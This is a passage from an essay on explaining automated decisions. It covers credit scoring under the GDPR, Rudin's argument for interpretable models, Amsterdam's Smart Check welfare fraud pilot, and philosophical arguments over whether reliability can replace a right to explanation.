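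Legal pressure may be changing the models. In April 2025, two months after the CJEU's judgment, SCHUFA announced a new score that would use twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with points that people can add up themselves. PPC Land does not establish that the judgment caused this change. But the Wiesbaden court used the announcement against SCHUFA, because its plan to publish the next scoring method made it hard to show why it had to conceal so much about the old one.

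The benefits came very late for the people who brought these cases. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced when the CJEU gave its judgment in 2025. The German claimant first asked SCHUFA about her score in August 2018. More than seven years later, she won a ruling that the regulator must act against SCHUFA, but that ruling was still open to appeal. Neither an explanation nor a fine paid to the state gives someone the loan or phone contract she needed at the time.

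The GDPR's right of access also helps only people who ask for an explanation. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day, and few of the people concerned are likely to ask, let alone go to court. The US system is better in this respect because a lender must at least tell every refused applicant that they can get its reasons.

Noyb coordinated access requests to the credit agency CRIF by 2,440 people, the closest thing to an audit of what people receive. According to Datenschutz notizen, the group examined more than 40,000 records of inquiries, in which CRIF had passed on over 28,000 scores, and found that explanations of the scoring were often cursory or inadequate. Noyb campaigns against such agencies, and people who join a campaign may not be typical customers. Noyb also could not check whether the clearer explanations were true, because it did not have CRIF's model.

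A regulator could check whether refusal letters give the real reasons by taking a random sample of refusals, changing the facts that each letter cites, running the company's model again and counting how often the decision changes. If a refusal had several causes, each sufficient on its own, the decision might not change even if the letter was honest, so the regulator would have to examine those cases individually. But the test would catch a lender that blamed low income when only the applicant's debt mattered. Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand the information they need to run it.

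## Would a model people can read avoid the dilemma?

A regulator has to test refusal letters against the lender's model because the letters and the scores are produced separately. If the lender decided with a model that people could read, such as its original two-fact formula, it could take the reasons straight from the model. Replacing the formula with a neural network makes sense only if the network gets more decisions right. The dilemma assumes this in its third premise, that the most accurate systems are opaque.

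### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known attack on this premise. By an explanation, she means a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the simpler model always agreed with the opaque one, the lender could throw the opaque model away and use the simpler one.
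2. So if the lender still needs the opaque model, the two must sometimes disagree, and the explanation is then wrong.
3. Someone who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.
4. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models, unless none is accurate enough.

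If the simpler model agrees with the opaque one 90% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 letters describe a decision the opaque model did not make.

The argument works against explanations that imitate the network, but Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong. A counterfactual obtained by running the network itself is true, even though it could not replace the network. Rudin doubts, however, that counterfactuals are enough for serious decisions.

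Rudin also has an argument that doesn't depend on faithfulness. People often have information that the model doesn't use, and they need to see which factors it already includes. COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it's left out. A clerk with the lender's formula could see that ten years of rent payments had played no part in the score.

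### Why an accurate model might also be simple

Rudin's case depends on the existence of accurate models that people can read, and she gives a reason to expect them. No one can identify a single best model from a finite set of records. On a test of 1,000 applicants, a model that is right 85% of the time in the long run could score anywhere from 83% to 87% by luck. Many different models will come close to the best score. Rudin calls these models the *Rashomon set* and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

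She presents this as a conjecture. A large set of good models could consist entirely of complicated ones, and for some kinds of data it may. As evidence that the set is often large, she notes that very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same records. But equally good models can disagree about an individual applicant, so choosing the readable one may change who gets a loan.

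Finding the simple model can be hard. One method, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for one set of Florida court records in under a minute.

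### Evidence from structured records

That list has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the list's error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

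The comparison is weaker evidence against opaque machine learning than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows only that a secret, elaborate score had no advantage over three rules, though Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning did. The list of rules isn't obviously acceptable. It predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and a reader can see that and object.

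A medical case gives a stronger reason to want a readable model. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others (Caruana, 2017). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) later applied a *generalised additive model* to the problem. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each fact, and the paper's version also has terms for pairs of facts. The lender's formula has this form, with one term for income, one for debt and one for the two together.

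According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks the researchers had trained on the same data years before. The model also showed that a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying. The pattern was real in the records, and the usual explanation is that doctors gave asthmatics faster and more intensive care. A hospital that followed the prediction might have sent asthmatics home without that care.

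Testing the model on more of the same records would not have exposed the danger, because the asthma pattern made its predictions more accurate. Someone who knew medicine had to read the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes repairing it by adding a missing fact that is closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. A post hoc tool might also have revealed the danger. Rudin accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed a similar fault in a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

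INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that researchers including Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 standard datasets. For almost 70% of the datasets, a small decision tree, a few rules or a simple linear model could replace the opaque model with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence against a universal trade-off between accuracy and readability, but the opaque model was better on about 30% of the datasets.

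Lending seems to be one of the cases where a readable model can match a black box. In 2018 FICO, a US credit scoring company, ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted an additive model that anyone could read, and it won one of the competition's prizes. Rudin reports that the opaque entries performed no better.

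She adds that readability can raise accuracy over time. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the records and correcting them.

However, opaque models for tables of data have improved since then. For years the strongest were boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that the *explainable boosting machine*, a modern additive model, is as accurate as boosted trees. But developers can now use large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. *TabTune* (2025) found that these networks were typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *Tabular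 Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), one of them, TabPFN-3, ranked borrowers by risk of default better than a leading boosted-tree method on 13 of 14 datasets.

Both studies compared opaque models with other opaque models. If additive models only match boosted trees, they may again trail the new networks by a few percentage points in accuracy. A two-point gap would mean 20 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 applicants. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) directly compared readable models with a neural network on one set of health and pollution data, and the readable models performed worse. The claim that the trade-off is a myth was better supported in 2018 than it is now, even for structured records. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some orderly intermediate calculations inside the new networks, which is encouraging,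 but a loan applicant could not use them to understand the reasons for the decision.

### Images, speech and free text

Rudin's main claim is about records whose entries already mean something, such as income or the number of past offences. A single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means nothing by itself, so a short rule about a few of them would be useless. INSEAD Knowledge lists face recognition, diagnosis from medical images and generative systems such as ChatGPT among the applications where an opaque model may be the only feasible choice.

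Rudin's reply for images is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. It may call a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known examples. These comparisons are part of the calculation, and the networks she describes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer can see which two heads it matched without knowing why they counted as similar.

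When the data is free text, a lender can sometimes avoid the problem by turning documents into meaningful entries before it scores anyone. Rudin's grid project did this with repair tickets. But if a language model does the conversion, the opacity only moves to that earlier step.

### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam tried a readable model on people applying for welfare. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check to take over from caseworkers the job of picking out applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes without warning, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes MIT Technology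 Review's account of a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine that used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city promised in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that staff would see which data had led to each label, and that humans would check every flagged case and make the final decision.

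A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, but wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should stop. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research site, mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its call to stop the experiment.

The developers then ran the model on a year of past applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

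| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, which shows how heavily needless investigations fall on each group. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as people with a Western one. On the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse. The measures conflict because investigators considered a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating (the figures imply 60%, compared with 47% of the Dutch). That difference may itself reflect the investigators' prejudices. When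 groups differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another.

The developers retrained the model to correct the bias, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The gap by nationality almost vanished, but full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, did worse. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

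The live pilot in 2023 ran for about three months and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test. With so few applications, some of the reversal may have been chance. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved flagging. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The register now marks Smart Check as out of use, but still lists the model's ability to judge applications better than staff as an advantage.

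Anyone could have read how each of the 15 facts changed a score, and the city let reporters do so, but reading the model did not reveal its faults. Testing outcomes group by group revealed the bias, and nothing in the model's terms could show whether past investigators had labelled people correctly. The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess flags.

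An opaque model trained on the same records would probably have had the same problems, so Amsterdam's experience is no reason to prefer one. The city's openness also made the investigation possible. Abandoning the model did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Better outcomes from a less accurate model

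The comparison so far has been between models' own error rates, but in medicine a doctor usually decides what to do with a model's output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a less accurate system may therefore be better for patients if doctors can understand it. Doctors may ignore a system they find opaque, even when following it would be better for their patients. Some want a system only to point out suspicious areas, which they then judge for themselves.

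As an invented example, suppose an opaque system is right for 92% of patients, a readable one for 88%, and doctors alone for 75%. Doctors follow the opaque system for 60% of patients and the readable one for 90%, and they are equally likely to follow a system when it is right and when it is wrong.

Opaque: 0.60 × 92% + 0.40 × 75% = 85.2%

Readable: 0.90 × 88% + 0.10 × 75% = 86.7%

The readable system does better despite being four points less accurate, but only if doctors follow it for at least 79% of patients. Whether they would is an empirical question. In the flat-pricing experiments, people who could see a model's formula followed it no more closely than people who couldn't, and were worse at catching its large mistakes. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that readable systems do better in some cases, which is reasonable. If doctors distrust an accurate system merely because it is opaque,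 a hospital could also try to change their minds by showing them the system's record.

### Large models and secret ones

A model gets harder to read as it grows. According to INSEAD Knowledge, people can understand at most about seven rules. An additive model that uses 15 facts has 15 curves and up to 105 terms for pairs of facts, and with 100 facts there could be 4,950 pairs. Developers normally keep only a few of the pairs, but a model of a readable type can still be too long for anyone to read.

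Rudin replies that decisions from a long model can still have short explanations. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as a short credit history together with a bad past loan. A refused applicant needs to see only one condition she met, which is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. But if she met three, no longer meeting one of them would not get her the loan. An auditor would still have to read all the conditions.

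Secrecy is harder to solve by design, because owners have reasons to keep their models secret. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from three published rules. If a secret model is too simple, outsiders may work it out from its outputs, so its owner has an incentive to make it complicated. The company also doesn't bear the harm if a typing error makes a score wrong and a defendant spends extra years in prison.

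She therefore suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Developers of interpretable models could receive a lump sum instead of licence fees. She concedes that applying the rule too broadly might drive companies out of areas where machine learning could help. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

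Either rule depends on someone searching hard for a good readable model, and a company that profits from its black box has little reason to do so. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods carefully and their rivals' methods badly, which makes the differences look larger than they are. A company could likewise tune the readable model badly in the comparison it reports. A regulator would learn more by giving the data, under suitable privacy protections, to an independent team and asking it to build the most accurate readable model it could.

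## Is an explanation owed if the system is shown to be reliable?

Some philosophers think the lender could use its network without explaining the network's decisions if an independent team had searched hard and found no readable model as accurate, and if tests showed that the network made fewer mistakes than clerks. They reject the dilemma's fourth premise, that nobody can scrutinise a decision without an explanation of it, because people can scrutinise the system's record instead.

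### Trusting what works

The best-known defence of the view that reliability is enough, even without an explanation, starts from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies people's moods. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much of the breast as possible would keep cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

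In 2019 the philosopher Alex London drew a lesson for AI from this history. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, quotes London's conclusion that putting explainability before accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Doctors have a duty to prevent harm to patients.
2. A less accurate system harms more patients, through missed diseases and needless tests.
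3. Where medicine doesn't understand what causes a disease or why a treatment works, testing results is a better guide than explaining them.
4. So in those areas, hospitals should put accuracy before explanation.

On this view, a hospital should treat a system like a drug and approve it only for uses in which it has been tested. A defender can explain even the case of the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care.

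The argument is harder to apply to lending. Premise 3 concerns areas where people don't understand the causes, but people do understand why heavy debt makes a loan harder to repay. Also, a doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, whereas more accurate lending decisions may mainly benefit the lender.

In 2021, Durán and Jongsma defended a related view they call computational reliabilism. Buijsman reports that they think a doctor can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by software if the software is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They require more than a good test score. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail even if it scored well, because experts don't regard the shape of a face as a sign of criminality.

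This requirement makes the view more plausible but brings back some of the need for explanation. Anyone can see that face software uses faces, but if a network takes in hundreds of facts about an applicant, experts can't judge whether the ones it relies on are suitable until somebody finds out which those are.

Being justified in believing an output is also different from being justified in acting on it. Buijsman connects the two through John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. A criminal trial is the usual example. But defendants can also answer the evidence against them, and Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, think justice requires this even when the court could reach the right verdict without hearing from them.

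### What a good record leaves out

Reliability is an average over cases. A network that is right 90% of the time gets 100 of every 1,000 loan applicants wrong, and its record doesn't show which ones. Someone who takes paracetamol for a headache soon finds out whether it worked, but nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To measure how reliable the network's refusals are, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the people it wanted to refuse.

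Average accuracy can also hide poor results for one group. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes software that is better than dermatologists at recognising cancerous moles but performs poorly on dark skin. A defender of reliability can call for testing each group separately, but this only helps the groups that someone thinks to test.

A good record can also go out of date. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. A lender can monitor its network for such a drop, but bad loans may take months or years to show up.

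A good record also doesn't show that the grounds of a decision were permissible. Krishnan argued in 2020 that regulators can detect discrimination from outcomes alone, by comparing how a system treats different groups. That would catch many cases. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine an otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances if she drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system doesn't always make people trust it. But it is also a problem for Krishnan's argument, because an audit of outcomes by race and sex could easily miss the rule about cars. The system could still be highly reliable on average, since few patients drive red sports cars.

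Buijsman makes a different objection that applies even if only outcomes matter. As Hatherley and colleagues argued about medicine, a more accurate system may not lead to better results when a person makes the final decision. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

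These results show that a hospital or lender should test the whole arrangement, including the people in it, but they don't show that explanations would improve it. Buijsman admits that common explanation tools have made little difference in experiments, and suggests this is because they haven't improved people's understanding of the systems. That may be right, but the benefits of better explanations are still mostly untested. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

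### Do people explain themselves any better?

Human decision-makers are not very transparent either. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it would be a double standard to demand more of machines. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) quotes their claim that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations". We usually accept the reasons people give for their decisions without a full account of what went on in their brains. If those reasons are often wrong, and people and machines don't differ in any relevant way, we should accept similar reasons from machines.

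NIST's report contains much of the psychology behind this argument. Phillips and colleagues assessed people against NIST's four principles and concluded that people have "only limited ability" to meet them. People readily explain their decisions, but having to put a judgment into words can make it worse. For example, they are poor at saying outright whether someone is lying but can do better when their judgment is measured indirectly. Most types of explanation that forensic scientists give juries are misleading or easily misunderstood, so they aren't meaningful in NIST's sense. People also misjudge their own ability, though they often know when they have just made a mistake.

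Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people can give inaccurate explanations of their own choices. In one that Peters describes, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Phillips and colleagues add that people are wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone.

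These experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how often a loan clerk does so when applying written criteria to a file. When people choose between two strangers' faces, they may have no clear reasons to report.

Peters objects that giving reasons also changes what people do next. When participants in the photograph study chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In a study of political opinions, false feedback changed people's stated views, and the change persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view they supposedly held. Similarly, a clerk who says she refused someone for lack of work experience will face criticism if she ignores work experience in the next file. A post hoc tool does not change the model it describes, so if it wrongly gives age as the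 reason when the model uses ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity.

This is a real difference, but it helps later applicants more than the first one. If the clerk invented her reason, the person she refused still doesn't know the real one, even if the clerk applies the invented reason faithfully from then on. Peters also infers from how rarely people are accused of inconsistency that their stated reasons are fairly reliable. But an applicant sees only the decision in her own case, so she could seldom notice an inconsistency.

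Even if people explain themselves as badly as machines do, that would justify a lower standard for machines only if we were right to accept people's poor explanations. In serious matters, we don't rely on those explanations alone. Judges publish their reasons, and other judges review them. According to Peters, Maclure argues that such institutions can make up for individuals' limitations. Choice blindness is therefore a good reason to have someone check the clerk's decisions as well as the network's.

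There are even grounds for holding the network to a higher standard than a clerk. The lender can change one entry in a file and run the network again, but it can't make a clerk forget the first version. A fault in the network also affects every applicant, while a clerk's prejudice affects only the people whose files she handles. Zerilli and colleagues have a better case against rejecting the network for lacking a complete causal account and returning the files to clerks, who can't give one either.

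Zerilli's later position is more demanding than the slogan about double standards suggests. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation in everyday terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, but that it must also match how the system behaves. The lender's false letter about low income would fail this test, because anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect a higher income to change the decision.

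### Is there a right to an explanation?

Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations that doesn't depend on whether explanations lead to better decisions. As Buijsman summarises it, the right rests on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to represent her own interests. She needs to know how the rules work so that she can pursue her goals under them, and to be able to hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. It matters that she can do this herself, even if a perfectly reliable system would have produced the same outcome.

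The argument needs three premises: that people have a strong interest in self-advocacy, that they can't advocate for themselves without explanations, and that this interest justifies the burden on whoever must provide them. The second is the easiest to question. A lender could publish its system's purpose, error rates and appeals procedure, which would help people object to the system as a whole. Buijsman, who has proposed this kind of disclosure, accepts that it wouldn't let someone challenge the reasoning in her own case. An applicant could check her record and challenge a refusal based on outdated information, but if her record is correct, she would have little basis for a challenge.

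Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can supply what such a right would require. Taylor starts from the idea that we can at least partly explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her mortgage because she has no long loan history, she knows what made the difference. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know the reason loan history matters. It could be evidence that people handle credit responsibly, or it could matter only because it goes with being well off, which would be a less fair basis for the decision.

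Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to explanation. It may be impossible to find out what made the difference in a complex system's decision. The system may have no reasons to give, any more than a cloud has reasons for raining. And such a right would require far more openness from institutions than people used to expect of bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, however it reaches its decisions.

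The first obstacle is often smaller than Taylor suggests, since a lender can change the debt entry and see whether the decision changes. The third is also less daunting in lending, where US law has required specific reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The second is the most serious, because nothing in a network explains why loan history is a fair thing to consider. But the lender chose the data, the prediction target and the threshold, and it can have reasons for those choices. Taylor acknowledges this and replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret. That secrecy doesn't show that the reasons are missing, and it is a reason to require companies to disclose more.

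Taylor also admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve individual autonomy. Figures showing that the lender treats groups equally would be useful to a regulator, but the refused applicant couldn't learn from them what to do next.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration of their cases, which they may fail to give when they use opaque systems. An applicant who has paid her rent on time for ten years might then complain that the lender never considered this record, even if it explained its refusal perfectly.

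### Would we still need machine learning?

Robbins thinks the demand for explainable AI is misdirected. Some decisions require explanations, Robbins argues, because of the harm they can do, whoever or whatever makes them. A parent, for example, wants an explanation when a child hits her brother but not when she starts dancing. Robbins sees no need to explain the decisions of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins considers it harmless because an operator can still notice a heart attack that the software misses, but concedes in a note that operators might stop listening for themselves.

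For decisions that do require explanations, such as loan refusals, Robbins sees a catch:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to let a person check whether the system used acceptable considerations.
2. She can check this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. If she knows that, a programmer can write those considerations into ordinary rules.
4. So there is no need for machine learning.

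The third step is the weak one. Babic and colleagues point out that a law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and admission test scores without knowing how to weigh them, and machine learning could find the best weights. Similarly, the lender may know that income and debt are acceptable considerations without knowing that adequate income combined with low debt should add an extra 0.20. People can also recognise an unacceptable consideration, such as religion, without a complete list of acceptable ones.

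Robbins also thinks explanations should go mainly to the person using the system, since an applicant can't tell whether her debt-to-income ratio is high enough to justify a refusal. That is often true, but she may be the only person who can see that the ratio is wrong.

### Requiring justification instead

Górski wanted companies to justify their decisions as well as explain them. Babic and colleagues propose to give up on explaining opaque systems and require only the justification. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the action. In their example, a man who fears he has a disease gives blood because he knows the blood service will test him for it. This motivating reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

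Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc tools are meant to provide motivating reasons but don't. People can still work out normative reasons from the facts of the case and moral principles, even when a system is opaque. Suppose a system ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants, placing 50 white patients in their fifties in poor health above 50 black patients in their twenties in good health. A patient in 57th place can see that this ranking needs defending even if they know nothing about the model. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and justifiable.

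Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every decision. Justifications matter most for sensitive decisions and for the distribution of scarce resources, and in less serious cases people might have to apply for one. Requiring a justification would make decision-makers commit to a claim that others can challenge and show respect for the person who lost out. Babic and colleagues don't want to automate the moral reasoning, so a large lender would need many people to write its justifications.

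The proposal works best for policies and patterns of decisions. A lender might convincingly justify refusing everyone whose chance of repaying is below 0.80. But that wouldn't justify refusing an applicant because her file still lists a debt she has repaid. To justify refusing her, the lender has to say which facts about her it relied on, and those facts have to be true. For individual decisions, a justification seems to need an accurate explanation and so can't replace it.

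Motivating reasons also matter when they are improper. Babic and colleagues compare justification with an appeal, in which a judge reviews the trial judge's stated reasons without asking what actually motivated her. But they accept in a note that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. Evidence that a network had refused someone because of her religion would be just as relevant, and somebody would have to investigate the network to find it.

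### Giving the opaque system a smaller role

As a compromise, Buijsman suggests keeping opaque systems but changing what they do. On this view, people need an explanation of the final decision. If a person makes that decision on grounds she understands, without being asked to approve or correct a machine's answer, she can explain it without explaining the machine.

One system for detecting sepsis suggests possibilities for doctors to consider and tests to run, instead of telling them whether a patient has the condition. The doctors base their diagnosis on the test results. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and a patient went for further tests if either saw signs of cancer. This arrangement detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved a good deal of work. A health insurer let its system approve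 straightforward claims automatically. An employee assessed every other claim without the system's help, so a person could explain every rejection.

The lender could copy the insurer by letting its network approve applicants who score 0.80 or more and sending everyone else to a clerk who doesn't see the score. The clerk might discover that the applicant has repaid her debt. If the clerk refused the loan, she could give her own reasons, but they might be inaccurate, as the psychology suggests, so somebody would still need to check a sample of her decisions. Knowing that the network had not approved the file could also make her more suspicious of it.

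Some decisions remain opaque under this arrangement. If the sepsis system fails to suggest a test that a patient needed, the doctors can explain their diagnosis from the tests they ran, but not why nobody ran the missing one. If the lender's network approves salaried people immediately but makes self-employed people wait for a clerk, the clerk can't explain the delay.

The drawbacks depend on how many cases the system can settle in the person's favour. If the lender's four kinds of applicant were equally common, the network would approve 250 of every 1,000 applicants and the clerk would have to decide the other 750. The lender would also lose any advantage the network had over the clerk in judging those cases. The drawbacks would be much smaller for an insurer if most of its claims were straightforward.
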